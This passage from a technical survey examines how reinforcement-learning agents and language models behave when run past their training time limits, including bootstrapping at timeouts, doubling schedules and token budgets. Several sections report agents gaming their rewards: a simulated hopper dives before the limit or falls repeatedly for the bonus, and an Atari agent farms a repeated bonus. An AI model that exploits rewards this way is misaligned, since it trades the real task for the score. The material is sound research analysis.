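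where $\pi(A_n \mid S_n)$ is the probability that the policy gives to action $A_n$ in state $S_n$, $N$ is the random stopping time, and $Q$ is the expected reward from that action until the run stops. The formula is the same as for a fixed $N$. One might expect an extra term for the policy's influence on $N$, but $Q$ already accounts for it: an action that shortens the run changes the sum of the rewards that follow.

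The randomness does matter for algorithms that pool states from many runs and average over them. The gradient then becomes

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}[N+1]\;\mathbb{E}_{s,a}\big[\nabla \log \pi(a \mid s)\, Q(s,a)\big]$$

where the second average is over the pooled states and actions. The first factor is the average number of steps in a run. Programmers often leave it out, on the grounds that a constant factor only rescales the *learning rate*, which sets the size of each update. But the factor isn't constant if the policy affects the length of the run. Leaving it out makes the updates relatively small when runs are long and relatively large when they are short.

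Borrell and colleagues tested this on three tasks. In the first, an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill, and a run stops only when the car reaches the top. Runs shortened from about 10,000 steps to about 100 during training, so the method without the factor ended up with an effective learning rate about 100 times higher than at the start. It did significantly worse than the two correct versions, and at some point its runs grew long enough to cause memory problems. A two-joint robot arm also learned faster with the correct formulas. In a 20-dimensional molecular dynamics simulation, training with the correct formulas converged roughly twice as fast.

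The comparison was fair in that each method got its own best learning rate, but it used plain gradient ascent. Most people use optimisers that rescale their updates automatically, which might remove part of the advantage. The missing factor does not change the direction of the gradient. It affects how quickly and reliably a policy improves, but not which policy is best.

### When only the average length is known

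An agent may know only the average length of its runs. Chatterjee and Doyen judge a plan by its return under the worst distribution of run lengths with that average. Suppose the average is 10 steps and the agent plans to jump on step 5. In the worst distributions, nearly every run stops after one step and a very rare run is extremely long. For example, if one run in 1,000 lasts 9,001 steps and the rest last one step, the average is still 10, and the plan loses about 9 per run. Planning to jump on any later step also loses about 9 in the worst case. Jumping on step 1 loses 8, and the best plan is never to jump.

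They prove that in any deterministic problem with finitely many states, some plan that ignores the clock has the best worst-case return. This surprised them, because the best plan may need a clock if the length is fixed or if the agent knows the full distribution. Their algorithm finds the best clock-free plan in polynomial time, while the same problem with a fixed length is NP-complete. Random transitions make the problem much harder. *Stochastic Processes with Expected Stopping Time* (2021) shows that it is then at least as hard as the Positivity problem, which asks whether a sequence defined by a linear recurrence ever goes negative.

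### Contract and interruptible algorithms

Computer scientists also faced unknown horizons when designing programs that must answer under time pressure. A *contract algorithm* receives its running time in advance and may have no useful answer before that time is up, whereas an *interruptible algorithm* can give an answer whenever someone stops it. Bernstein, Perkins and colleagues note in *Scheduling Contract Algorithms on Multiple Processors* (2002) that contract algorithms are often easier to design, while interruptible ones are more convenient to use. A policy that follows a plan for exactly $T$ steps resembles a contract algorithm.

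Russell and Zilberstein (1991), in *Composing Real-Time Systems*, found a way to turn the first kind into the second. Run the contract algorithm for 1 unit of time, then start it again for 2 units, then 4, then 8, and keep the latest finished answer. The contract of length $2^k$ finishes at time

$$1 + 2 + 4 + \dots + 2^k = 2^{k+1} - 1$$

The next one finishes at $2^{k+2} - 1$. The worst moment to interrupt is just before that, when the longest finished contract still has length $2^k$. The ratio of elapsed time to useful time is then

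$$\frac{2^{k+2} - 1}{2^k} < 4$$

So at any time $t > 1$, the program has an answer at least as good as a contract of length $t/4$ would give. For example, if the program is interrupted just before time 31, its answer comes from the contract of length 8. It spent another 7 units on earlier contracts, whose answers have been replaced, and nearly 16 on the unfinished one.

Doubling is the best choice of growth rate. If each contract is $b$ times as long as the last, the worst ratio approaches $b^2/(b-1)$. This reaches its minimum of 4 at $b = 2$ and is 4.5 at both $b = 1.5$ and $b = 3$. Zilberstein, Charpillet and Chassaing proved in *Real-Time Problem-Solving with Contract Algorithms* (1999) that no schedule on a single processor does better. *Decision-Theoretic Approaches for Improved Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (2025) adds that, under very mild assumptions, only doubling schedules achieve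 4. With two processors the best ratio is about 2.6, and it approaches 1 as the number of processors grows.

A forecast of the stopping time helps if it is accurate. *Contract Scheduling with Distributional and Multiple Advice* (Angelopoulos, Bienkowski and colleagues, 2024) describes schedules that achieve a factor of 2 when a single forecast is exactly right and still guarantee 4 when it is wrong. This works by shifting the doubling schedule so that a contract finishes at the forecast time. If the forecast is 60 minutes, a 30-minute contract can finish on time. But if the interruption comes after 59 minutes, the longest finished contract is only 15 minutes, and the factor is back to almost 4. A forecast that is a probability distribution guarantees a factor of about 2.77 on average, and for the hardest such distribution, performance declines smoothly as the forecast gets worse.

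### The doubling trick for bandits

A *multi-armed bandit* is a decision problem modelled on a row of slot machines, or arms, with unknown average payouts. The agent must try the arms to learn which is best, but every pull of a worse arm earns less on average. Its *regret* is the expected difference between what it earns and what it would have earned by always pulling the best arm. Some of the best algorithms require the total number of pulls, $T$, in advance to set how much they explore.

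The *doubling trick* removes that requirement. The agent guesses a horizon and runs the algorithm. If the run outlasts the guess, the agent doubles the guess and starts the algorithm again from scratch. Suppose the algorithm's regret is at most $a\sqrt{T}$ when it knows $T$, where $a$ is a constant. With stages of length 1, 2, 4 and so on up to $2^k$, the total regret is at most

$$a\left(1 + \sqrt{2} + \sqrt{4} + \dots + \sqrt{2^k}\right) < \frac{\sqrt{2}}{\sqrt{2}-1}\,a\sqrt{2^k} \approx 3.41\,a\sqrt{2^k}$$

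The last stage starts only if $T$ is at least $2^k$, so the regret is at most 3.41 times the original bound. *What Doubling Tricks Can and Can't Do for Multi-Armed Bandits* (Besson and Kaufmann, 2018) finds that a growth rate of about 2.62 lowers this factor to 3.33.

When each arm's payouts follow an unchanging distribution, good algorithms have regret that grows only like $\log T$, much more slowly than $\sqrt{T}$. Doubling the guess does not preserve this rate. A stage of length $2^i$ adds regret proportional to $i$, and there are about $\log_2 T$ stages, so the total grows like $(\log T)^2$. By this simple calculation, regret after about a million pulls is nine or ten times that of an algorithm that knew $T$, and the factor keeps rising. Besson and Kaufmann prove that multiplying the guess by a different constant does not avoid the problem. Squaring the guess each time does, because the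 logarithm of the guess then doubles at every stage and the last few stages account for most of the regret. The same schedule comes close to preserving $\sqrt{T}$ regret, but may not quite do so.

Restarting also discards everything the agent has learned. Luo and Schapire (2013), in *Towards Minimax Online Learning with Unknown Time Horizon*, propose an alternative for a harder problem in which an adversary sets the losses. The learner treats the horizon as if it were drawn from a chosen distribution. In each round, it averages the choices it would make for all the horizons still possible. For a suitable family of distributions, the regret stays of order $\sqrt{T}$ whatever the real horizon is, and in their experiments the method beat the doubling trick. A constant chance of stopping in each round is not a suitable distribution, because it works well on average over random horizons but can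 give large regret at a particular one.

They also show that, with two actions and an adversary who can stop the game at will, every learner that doesn't know the horizon sometimes has at least $\sqrt{2}$ times the regret it could have had if it did. In the simplest version of their problem, an unknown horizon drawn at random adds no regret on average, provided that the adversary doesn't know it either. Knowing the horizon matters much more in the Last Moment problem with a uniform limit, where an agent that could see the limit would earn 1 instead of 0.1.

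For harder learning problems, the guarantees can be too weak to be useful. *Algorithm Design and Stronger Guarantees for the Improving Multi-Armed Bandits Problem* (2025) applies doubling to arms whose rewards rise the more they are pulled. Each stage spends half its time estimating how good the best arm is and the other half using that estimate. With 10 arms and a mid-range value for the algorithm's main parameter, the theorem guarantees less than a hundred-thousandth of the best possible reward. The algorithm's actual performance is presumably far better.

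### Why restarts matter

Both methods assume that a failed guess does no lasting harm. Each new contract starts from the original problem, and a slot machine's average payout doesn't depend on how often someone has played it. But when an agent acts in the world, restarting its algorithm doesn't undo the effects of its earlier actions.

Sometimes the agent can undo its actions, but doing so takes extra time or effort. Bernstein and colleagues point out that contract schedules are closely related to the problem of a robot searching for a goal on a line without knowing its direction or distance. The robot walks 1 unit one way, returns, walks 2 units the other way, returns, walks 4 units the first way, and so on. Each outward walk corresponds to a contract, but the robot also has to walk back. The return trips raise the worst-case factor from 4 to 9, so the robot may have to walk almost 900 metres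 to find a goal 100 metres away.

If the agent can't go back, the guarantee no longer holds. In the Last Moment problem, the best plan for a one-step run is to jump, so an agent that starts with a guess of 1 falls into the trap before it can try a guess of 2. A larger first guess only postpones the jump. The fishing fleet from the previous section is an intermediate case, because each restart begins with a depleted stock, but the stock can recover.

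The Last Moment agent can at least play safe by never jumping, but other irreversible decisions have no safe choice. The saver from the previous section can spend a growing account only once. If the saver plans to spend it on step 100, they earn nothing if the run stops at step 99, and only 100 out of a possible million if it lasts a million steps. Without some idea of how long the run will last, the saver can't pick a fixed step that guarantees any particular share of the best return.

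## Simulated robots, gridworlds and Atari games run past the limit

In the Last Moment problem, the agent jumps into the trap because doing so earns it more reward. Experiments with simulated robots and games can show whether a neural network that learns by trial and error does the same, and how much this lowers its score in a longer run. The cleanest test would be to train a policy under one limit, stop its learning, and run it under another. Few experimenters have done exactly that. Some also remove the limit during training, which tests how the policy learns, while others change only when they read the score, which tests how performance is measured.

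### The hopper that dives

Pardo and colleagues trained Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, in episodes of 300 time steps, a little over two seconds of simulated time. Hopper earns reward for moving forward and a bonus for each time step it stays up. The episode ends early if Hopper's body drops below 0.7 metres. They used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which improves a policy through many small updates, and gave some of the policies the remaining time as an extra input.

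The time-aware policies learned to hop, then throw the robot forward just before the limit to gain a little more distance. The policies without a clock never learned this final dive. With a discount factor of 1, their training became unstable, and the robot ended up staying in place to collect the bonus for not falling.

Pardo and colleagues expect the dive to end in a fall if the simulation continues, but they don't report testing this. The prediction seems safe, and the fall would be serious because Wan and colleagues note that Hopper can't get up again. It is harder to predict how the trained policy would react to an unfamiliar clock reading. In a 600-step run with 600 steps on the clock, the robot might hop normally, dive at once or do something else, and we can't tell which from the experiment.

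A clock can also lead an agent to take more risks. In another of their tasks, a car sits in a slow queue, nine slots from its exit. Staying in the queue moves it forward one slot half the time. Overtaking moves it forward 80% of the time but causes a crash 10% of the time. With nine steps left, the car must advance on every step to reach the exit, and the probability of that is 13% if it always overtakes and 0.2% if it always waits. With unlimited time, a car that always waits eventually reaches the exit, while one that always overtakes crashes about two times in three (assuming that a failed attempt otherwise leaves it where it was). The time-aware policies learned to switch to overtaking when time ran short. If their clock wrongly showed nine steps left, they would presumably take those risks unnecessarily.

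Removing the clock prevents both problems but can make policies perform worse. Pardo and colleagues compared policies with and without a clock on 19 standard control tasks, and those with a clock did better on many of them. With a discount factor of 0.99, the two kinds often performed equally well at first. The policies without a clock then stopped improving once they were good enough to reach the time limit regularly, because similar-looking states now led to very different returns.

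### Bootstrapping at the timeout

If the limit exists only for convenience, partial-episode bootstrapping removes this confusion without a clock. It relies on splitting a state's value into the reward before the cutoff and the reward after it:

$$v(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[R_1 + \gamma R_2 + \dots + \gamma^{k-1} R_k\right] + \gamma^{k}\,\mathbb{E}\left[v(S_k)\right]$$

Here $k$ is the number of steps left before the cutoff, $R_1$ to $R_k$ are the rewards on those steps, and $S_k$ is the agent's state at the cutoff.

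A learner that treats the timeout as a true ending drops the last term. Suppose a robot earns a reward of 1 per step and could continue forever. With $\gamma = 0.99$, its state is always worth 100. Without the last term, the same state appears to be worth 95 with 300 steps to go, 63 with 100 to go, and 1 with 1 to go. A learner that can't observe how many steps remain can only average these values.

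Partial-episode bootstrapping restores the term $\gamma\,\hat v(s')$ to the learning target at a timeout, and later updates carry the correction back to earlier states. Pardo and colleagues made a small change to the code, removing the library component that reported timeouts as endings and letting PPO use the estimated value of the last state whenever an episode stopped without a true ending.

A small gridworld shows what this does to a policy. The agent starts in a random cell and has three steps. One corner is worth 50, the opposite corner is worth 20, each move costs 1, and staying put is free. Three versions of the same tabular learning algorithm ended up with three different policies:

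| Learner | Learned behaviour | Best plan for |
|---|---|---|
| Time-aware | Go to a goal if there is time, otherwise stay put | A three-step limit |
| Standard | Always head for the nearest goal | Neither case |
| Partial-episode bootstrapping | Always head for the goal worth 50 | No limit |

The standard learner gets both cases wrong. It heads for goals it can't reach in three steps, and it undervalues the large goal for an agent with unlimited time. In a cell that isn't next to a goal, the timeout cuts off the next cell's value in a third of the updates, so the learner counts only two thirds of that value on average. By the formula Pardo and colleagues derive, a cell seven moves from the large goal would then be worth about 1.4. With bootstrapping it is worth about 40, far more than the 19 from stepping into an adjacent small goal.

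No training episode lasted longer than three steps, so the bootstrapping agent learned routes it had never travelled from end to end. It could do this because the random starts covered every cell and the value estimates joined the short pieces together. Pardo and colleagues warn that the method needs reliable estimates, and recommend varied starting states when short episodes from a fixed start can't reach the whole environment.

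The longest test also used Hopper. Pardo and colleagues report that a policy trained with bootstrapping on short episodes could hop for at least a million steps, or about two hours. Their introduction gives the training limit as 200 steps, but their description of the experiment gives it as 300. An earlier version of the paper, from 2017, also gives 200 steps for the million-step result. The run was either 5,000 or about 3,300 times as long as a training episode. Hopping is a repeating cycle, so the states late in a run probably look much like those near the start, which makes the extrapolation easier than you would expect from those ratios.

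The published comparison doesn't fully support that claim. Pardo and colleagues let evaluation runs of Hopper and the two-legged Walker last up to a million steps, but their graphs show the discounted return with $\gamma = 0.99$. The first 300 steps account for 95% of the weight in that score, so a robot that fell at step 1,000 would score almost exactly as well as one that never fell. Bootstrapping clearly beat standard PPO by this measure, even when standard PPO was trained on 1,000-step episodes, but most of that advantage must come from better movement early in the run.

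A cube-pushing task avoids this weakness. The agent controls a ball and earns 1 each time it pushes a cube onto a target, and then a new target appears elsewhere. Training episodes lasted 50 steps, usually enough for one target. In evaluation the agent had 1,000 steps, and the score was the number of targets reached. Policies trained with bootstrapping reached far more targets than the standard ones. The task directly tests transfer to a run 20 times as long and is the best such test in the paper, although the long run consists of many short problems like those in training.

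Mishandled timeouts also harm *experience replay*, in which an algorithm stores past steps in a buffer and learns from random samples of them. How often timeouts occur in a given state depends on how the agent behaved at the time, so old samples become misleading as the policy changes. In a gridworld with a 200-step limit, Pardo and colleagues found that a larger buffer severely slowed standard learning, but that buffer size made almost no difference with bootstrapping.

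### Policies with the wrong clock

An engineer could run a time-aware policy past its training length without retraining it by holding its time-to-go input constant. Karnik tested this on six simulated robot tasks in *Towards Stable Reinforcement Learning in Non-Episodic Tasks* (2023), a master's thesis at MIT, using runs much longer than the training episodes. The thesis reports only "limited evidence of improvements" in average return.

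That result is consistent with the frozen-clock bound, which assumes that the policy has learned the best action for every combination of state and clock reading. A walker's clock shows its full value only at the start of a training episode, when the robot is standing still or just setting off. If the clock is frozen at that value, the network soon receives it while the robot is moving at full speed, a combination that never occurred in training. This may explain the weak gains in the thesis, but they could also have been small because the original policies already performed well.

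Karnik also studied simulated household tasks, in which a robot chains several learned skills together. Many failures came from objects that were not stable where the robot had put them, and from a fixed task plan that did not recover from errors. A skill can evidently meet its own stopping condition and still leave objects in a state that causes later skills to fail. One remedy under consideration was to make the robot hold the object at its goal for longer before the episode could end. Following the learned policy with a separate corrective movement raised success at setting a table from 41.8% to 65.3%.

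Pan (2026), in *TAPE*, ran a more direct test by training seven kinds of agent with a time limit of 32 steps and testing them with 64. The agent has to turn a row of 32 cells, each 0 or 1, to all zeros. At every step it flips one cell, and then a hidden rule updates every cell based on its own value and those of its neighbours. Pan averaged the results over 20 random seeds.

| Test rules | Success with 32 steps | Success with 64 steps | Relative drop |
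|---|---|---|---|
| Used in training | 6.2–8.2% | 5.9–7.8% | 4–6% |
| Held out | 3.6–5.6% | 3.1–4.8% | 14–15% |

Pan describes the drop as 10–20%. The table supports this for the held-out rules but not for the training rules. In absolute terms no agent lost more than 0.8 percentage points, since all of them failed at least nine times in ten to begin with. Even a planner that knew the hidden rule, but could search only a limited number of action sequences, succeeded just 18.7% of the time. (The table's "final distance" column adds nothing, because every entry equals one minus the success rate.)

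The drop in success is odd. An episode ends as soon as the agent succeeds, so a policy that behaved as before during the first 32 steps would keep all its old successes and might add new ones. The agents must therefore have acted differently within those steps. The likely cause is their clock, which shows elapsed time as a fraction of the limit. When the limit doubles, the clock runs at half speed, so at step 16 it shows a quarter instead of a half. If so, the experiment measures the effect of rescaling the clock and provides little evidence about whether the agents can keep acting sensibly after step 32. A test with the clock left at its old speed, or removed, would separate the effect of rescaling from the effect of running longer.

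### Goals farther away than in training

Horizon can also mean the distance to a goal. In *Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Myers, Ji and Eysenbach (2025) trained agents to reach nearby goals and then gave them distant ones. A distant goal takes more steps to reach, but the unfamiliar part comes at the start, and the problem becomes familiar as the agent gets closer. A robot that keeps running past its time limit may instead end up in situations less and less like those in its training.

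Their explanation for success on distant goals is *planning invariance*. Let $\pi(a \mid s, g)$ be the probability that the policy takes action $a$ in state $s$ when its goal is $g$, and let $w$ be a waypoint that a planner picks on the way to $g$. The policy is planning-invariant if

$$\pi(a \mid s, g) = \pi(a \mid s, w)$$

So the agent acts the same way whether it is told to reach the final goal or the waypoint. Myers and colleagues measure how much of its success rate an agent keeps without waypoints, and an agent that keeps all of it gets no benefit from planning.

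The proof that this helps repeatedly doubles the distance over which the policy is optimal. Suppose the policy is optimal from every state for all goals within distance $c$. A goal at a distance just under $2c$ has a waypoint halfway along the shortest route, and the policy already takes the best action towards that waypoint. Planning invariance means it takes the same action towards the goal. The policy is therefore optimal out to $2c$, then to $4c$, and so on. The argument requires success on nearby goals everywhere in the environment, and it doesn't cover states that never appeared in training. It also fails for a policy without planning invariance, which can be optimal up to a certain distance and wrong one step beyond it.

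One way to get planning invariance is to choose actions with a *quasimetric*, a measure of distance that obeys the triangle inequality,

$$d(s,g) \le d(s,w) + d(w,g)$$

but may differ by direction, as it would between walking uphill and downhill. Some neural networks satisfy this inequality by design, before they have seen any data. In a simple navigation task, Myers and colleagues estimated travel times from short journeys and then shortened them wherever a route through some third state was quicker. The resulting policy kept nearly all its success on distant goals.

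Neural networks did this less well. To compare them, Myers and colleagues estimated $\eta$, the fraction of the success rate that remains after each doubling of the distance. On the navigation task, $\eta$ was about 0.8 for a quasimetric network and about 0.5 for networks based on straight-line distance. Networks with more planning invariance generally had a higher $\eta$. The exception was a random policy, which is perfectly planning-invariant because it ignores its goal, but is also bad at reaching nearby goals.

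They attach special importance to an $\eta$ of one half. Adding up the success rates at all distances, in units of the training distance, gives a worst-case total "reach" of

$$1 + \frac{\eta}{1 - 2\eta}$$

when $\eta$ is below one half, and infinity otherwise. Each doubling covers twice as much new distance as the one before, so the sum grows without limit if at least half the success survives. Infinite reach is less impressive than it sounds. With $\eta = 0.8$, an agent that always succeeds at the training distance would succeed about half the time at 8 times that distance, and about a tenth of the time at 1,000 times.

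The formula also assumes that $\eta$ stays constant, and in harder tasks it doesn't. The conference version of *Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* reports tests of a four-legged "ant" in a winding maze and of a simulated humanoid, both trained on goals within 10 metres:

| Distance doubled | Ant, quasimetric | Ant, standard | Humanoid, quasimetric | Humanoid, standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
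| 5 m to 10 m | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 15 m to 30 m | 0.93 | 0.10 | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| 25 m to 50 m | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.16 |

Each entry is the success rate at the longer distance divided by the rate at the shorter one. The quasimetric network makes a large difference for the ant at 30 metres and a modest one for the humanoid. By 50 metres every ratio is well below one half. The ratios don't show the success rates themselves, so an agent that rarely reaches a goal at 15 metres could still score well in the second row. These experiments do test transfer, but their lesson for time limits is indirect. A policy can handle longer tasks than it trained on if its structure lets it treat a long task like a short one.

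### Training without a time limit

If short episodes cause the problem, one possible remedy is to train without them. Wan and colleagues trained four popular algorithms on five simulated robot tasks that never reset. On three of the tasks (swimming, standing up from the floor, and walking as an ant), no algorithm learned a reasonable policy in more than half of its runs.

They then added random resets, with a chance per step of 1 in 100, 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000, and compared the best of the three with no resets. Picking the best of three somewhat overstates their benefit. For soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that rewards a policy for keeping its actions varied, resets made the advantage over random behaviour about 15 times as large in the swimming task, 3 times in standing up, and 2.5 times for the ant.

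The resets helped for different reasons in different tasks. The humanoid that had to stand up got stuck in a low position, and a reset freed it. The swimmer's input included an angle that kept accumulating as the body turned. In one run, the angle drifted to about −50 radians, or eight full turns, within a million steps, so the network kept receiving values it had never received before, although the body was in a familiar pose. When Wan and colleagues wrapped the angle so that it returned to its starting value after a full turn, SAC's advantage over random behaviour became about 11 times as large without any resets.

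The swimmer example suggests how a policy could fail after its trained limit even without a clock. Any input that keeps growing during a run, such as a distance, a counter or an unwrapped angle, will eventually leave the range that short episodes covered. Wan and colleagues observed the drift during training rather than in a finished policy, but the fix would be the same.

Farrahi and Mahmood (2025), in *Learning Without Time-Based Embodiment Resets in Soft-Actor Critic*, found that a two-joint arm learned to touch a series of targets when it was reset every 50 steps. Without resets, it learned much more slowly or failed in most of ten runs, and it visited a narrower range of states. The arm often froze or pressed against the limit of a joint. They attribute this to the network's estimates of action values, which can be so much higher for some actions than for the rest that the agent repeats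 those actions for long periods.

Two remedies restored the lost performance in simulation. One normalises the signals inside the value network so that its estimates spread less widely. The other makes the policy more random whenever its average reward stops improving. Only the second also worked on a physical arm, in a single trial. On Hopper and Walker, none of the tested methods failed without time-based resets, perhaps because the simulator still stood the robot up after every fall.

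Those remaining resets can produce the dive without any time limit. Farrahi and Mahmood returned Hopper to its starting position after each fall, but continued the run and kept counting reward. The robot learned to dive forward, fall, restart and dive again. Diving is faster than hopping, so in most runs this earned a higher average reward than ordinary training did. But the reward between restarts stayed below 1,000, roughly what the robot would get for standing still throughout a normal episode. Removing the bonus for staying up and subtracting 500 from the reward for each fall restored proper hopping. In both versions of the task, diving increases reward because a timeout or an unpenalized restart removes the consequences of falling.

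Wan and colleagues saw similar behaviour in a comparison of training objectives, which can be mistaken for a test of time limits. They trained policies in two ways, one that counted reward after a fall and one that stopped counting there, with a penalty of 10 per fall in both. They then ran the policies for 10,000 steps. With SAC, humanoids trained the first way fell about 164 times per run and earned a reward of 8.0 per step, while those trained the second way fell 1.4 times and earned 6.2. The training tasks were otherwise the same, so the objective explains the difference. In a further experiment, raising the penalty for a fall from 1 to 100 cut the number of falls from about 215 to 2, with almost no loss of other reward.

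In theory, policies meant to run for longer should be trained with a discount factor closer to 1, but most of the policies that Wan and colleagues trained got worse when they raised it from 0.99 to 0.999. With SAC, the humanoid lost about two thirds of its advantage over random behaviour. A likely reason is that every value estimate contains the average reward divided by $1-\gamma$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. If a robot's average reward is 5 per step, this common term grows from 500 to 5,000, and the small differences between good and bad actions become harder to learn. Subtracting a running estimate of the average reward from each reward reduced the loss in performance but didn't eliminate it.

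### Atari scores and the time cap

Researchers have often tested learning algorithms on about 60 Atari games but disagreed about how long a game may last. Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019) point out in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* that some papers stop each game after 5 minutes and others after 30. In easy games such as Atlantis and Enduro, a good agent never dies, so its score is roughly proportional to the time allowed and about six times as high with the 30-minute limit.

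They trained two agents, Rainbow and an improved version called Rainbow-IQN, without a practical cap, and recorded the scores after 5 minutes, after 30 minutes and at the end of the game. On their scale, random play is 0% and the human world record is 100%:

| Agent | Measure | 5 minutes | 30 minutes | No cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rainbow | Median | 2.35% | 2.61% | 2.83% |
| Rainbow | Mean | 14.86% | 17.09% | 24.54% |
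| Rainbow | Records beaten | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Rainbow-IQN | Median | 2.61% | 2.81% | 3.13% |
| Rainbow-IQN | Mean | 17.62% | 20.18% | 30.89% |
| Rainbow-IQN | Records beaten | 0 | 1 | 4 |

The agents trained without a cap and played the same way no matter when the experimenters read the score, so the table can't show how a policy trained on 5-minute games would do in the sixth minute. The median hardly moves because the agent plays badly in a typical game, however long it lasts, while the mean rises because the agent can continue almost indefinitely in a few games.

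A short time cap can hide differences between good agents, since all of them reach it and get nearly the same score. In Asteroids, Rainbow-IQN learned to survive indefinitely in all five training runs, while Rainbow did so in none. Capped scores also can't be fairly compared with human world records, many of which took hours of play.

Longer games exposed faults in the emulator. *BattleZone* consistently got stuck, and *Yar's Revenge* occasionally did. Even 20 hours of random actions then neither earned reward nor ended the game. In *Asterix*, the emulator gave a reward of minus one million when the score reached one million, so an almost perfect agent could finish with a lower score than a weaker one. *Video Pinball* and *Defender* had the same fault.

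Toromanoff and colleagues recommend capping games at 100 hours and ending any game after 5 minutes without reward. The 5-minute rule ends frozen games without cutting off an agent that is still scoring, but it doesn't stop an agent that has found a small, endless source of reward. In *Bank Heist*, for example, their agent learned to leave and re-enter a level to collect the same bonus repeatedly until the game timed out.

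Azizzadenesheli and Anandkumar (2018), in *Efficient Exploration through Bayesian Deep Q-Networks*, ran into the cap by accident. Their agent's score in Atlantis kept jumping to about 3 million after some 20 million training steps and then stopped rising. It had reached the episode limit built into the software library. When they removed the limit, the score went from 3.24 million to 62 million. (The library's limit was probably longer than half an hour, as Toromanoff and colleagues consider even 2.3 million impossible in 30 minutes.)

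The agent kept learning after the limit was removed, so the 19-fold rise isn't clear evidence of extrapolation. Nobody took a policy trained only on capped games and tested it in uncapped ones. Some of the increase must come from longer play by an agent that had already learned to survive, but the published scores don't show how much came from further training.

Removing the limit also made the agent lose some of its skill at the beginning of the game. The agent learned from a replay buffer that held its latest million steps, and one very long game filled half of it. The network became excellent at the late game, but after the long game ended, the agent lost a few games quickly before it recovered and scored 30 million. Azizzadenesheli and Anandkumar suggest a larger buffer, storing fewer steps from late in the game, or training separate models for the later stages, but they did not try any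 of them.

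## Language models given more or less room than in training

A language model writes one token at a time, and each token is an action. Its state is its entire input so far, which consists of the question, its own text and, for an agent, the results of earlier actions. The episode truly ends when the model produces an end-of-answer token, and it times out when the model uses up its token budget. For an agent that runs code or calls other software, one step is usually a whole turn, made up of one action and the environment's reply. A turn budget limits the number of turns. With either budget, the policy's input shows roughly how long the episode has run, because it contains everything the model has written.

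A language model working on a maths problem typically earns 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for anything else, so it earns nothing if it reaches the length limit before finishing its answer. A simulated robot such as Hopper, by contrast, collects reward at every time step, so a timeout takes away only what it would have earned later.

Most of the experiments below use *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), which makes several attempts at each problem and compares the reward $R_i$ of each attempt with the rest of the group:

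$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

Training makes every token of an attempt more likely if the advantage $A_i$ is positive and less likely if it is negative. If 4 of 16 attempts are correct, each of those has an advantage of 1.73 and each of the other 12 has −0.58. An attempt that would have reached the right answer 50 tokens after the limit gets the same −0.58 as one that was nonsense from the start. Training therefore directly penalizes long attempts. Partial-episode bootstrapping would give an unfinished attempt credit for its progress, but it requires value estimates, which GRPO doesn't compute.

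### Stopping near the limit or drifting past it

Wu and colleagues describe two ways that models fail on problems that need more tokens than training allowed. The models either stop near the trained length, with plenty of tokens left, or continue and become wordy and repetitive.

Wu and colleagues' example of early stopping is Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a small open model. On 30 problems from HMMT 2025, a student maths competition, it finished 99% of its answers within 16,000 tokens, although it accepts inputs of about 262,000. Its developers haven't published the length limit they used in training. Wu and colleagues inferred a limit of about 16,000 tokens from the length at which the model stops. The example therefore can't show that the limit caused the stopping.

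Setlur, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *e3*, trained models on the same easy maths problems with limits of 4,000, 8,000 and 16,000 tokens, then tested them with up to 32,000. The model trained at 4,000 did best when the test also allowed 4,000. It gained nothing between 8,000 and 32,000, and often stopped early with a wrong answer. Since only the limit differed, this is good evidence that training with a short limit makes a model stop early.

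But when the test allowed 16,000 tokens, the model trained with a limit of 16,000 did worse than the one trained with a limit of 8,000. Setlur and colleagues attribute this to noisy training updates, a common problem when a model makes thousands of choices and gets a single reward at the end.

The cause of the repetition is less certain. In these runs, the model already tended to repeat earlier passages once its text passed a certain length, which was the main obstacle to training with even longer answers. So the length limit in reinforcement learning can't be the whole cause, although a short limit leaves the repetition uncorrected.

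Inserting the word "Wait" whenever a model is about to stop also forces it to continue. Setlur and colleagues found that this used extra tokens much less effectively than their own training method did, apparently because it doesn't teach the model how to continue.

### How e3 chooses its training limits

A failed attempt can make later answers longer or shorter, depending on how it failed. If the model finished with a wrong answer, the penalty falls partly on the token that ended the answer, so the model becomes more likely to continue and try something else. If the model ran out of room, it never produced that token, and the penalty falls only on the steps that kept the attempt going. Training should therefore lengthen answers when most failed attempts finish, and shorten them when most run out of room.

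Setlur and colleagues show the lengthening effect in a toy problem. A learner guesses among 100 options, one of which is correct, and can give up at any point. With a limit of 100 guesses, ordinary training raised the average length of an attempt from 15 guesses to 45. Once the learner found the right option fairly often, it learned to pick it quickly, and its attempts became shorter again. Without penalties for failure, neither the length nor the reward improved.

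If each guess is wrong with probability $p$, independently of the others, then $k$ guesses are all wrong with probability $p^k$. At $p = 0.9$, ten guesses include a right one 65% of the time, and twenty do so 88% of the time. A model benefits from the extra guesses only if it can identify a right one.

In Countdown, where the model must combine given numbers to reach a target, it can check a proposed equation fairly reliably. Models trained on this task with 512 or 1,024 tokens kept improving at 8 to 16 times that length. The same starting model is bad at checking multiplications of long numbers, and on that task 16 times the training length improved accuracy by at most 2%. After Setlur and colleagues fine-tuned the model on worked examples that included checks, it kept improving beyond the training length in multiplication too.

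Their full method, e3, raises the difficulty of the problems and the token limit together. At each stage it uses the smallest reasonable limit $B$ for which

$$J(2B) \le 1.2\,J(B)$$

where $J(B)$ is the model's current score on that stage's problems when it may use $B$ tokens. Suppose a model solves 40% of them with 4,000 tokens, 55% with 8,000 and 60% with 16,000. Doubling the limit from 4,000 would multiply the score by 1.38, so a 4,000-token limit would punish many attempts that were on their way to a right answer. Doubling it from 8,000 multiplies the score by only 1.09, so the rule selects 8,000. A larger limit would mostly add noise and cost.

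They used this rule to guide the training of Qwen3-1.7B, first on easy problems with a limit of 8,000 tokens and then on medium and hard ones with a limit of 16,000. The final model kept improving as its limit was raised to 32,000 tokens, twice the largest used in training. It solved 43.8% of the problems in AIME 2025, another maths competition, compared with 35.5% for the starting model. Other open models they tested gained almost nothing between 16,000 and 32,000 tokens.

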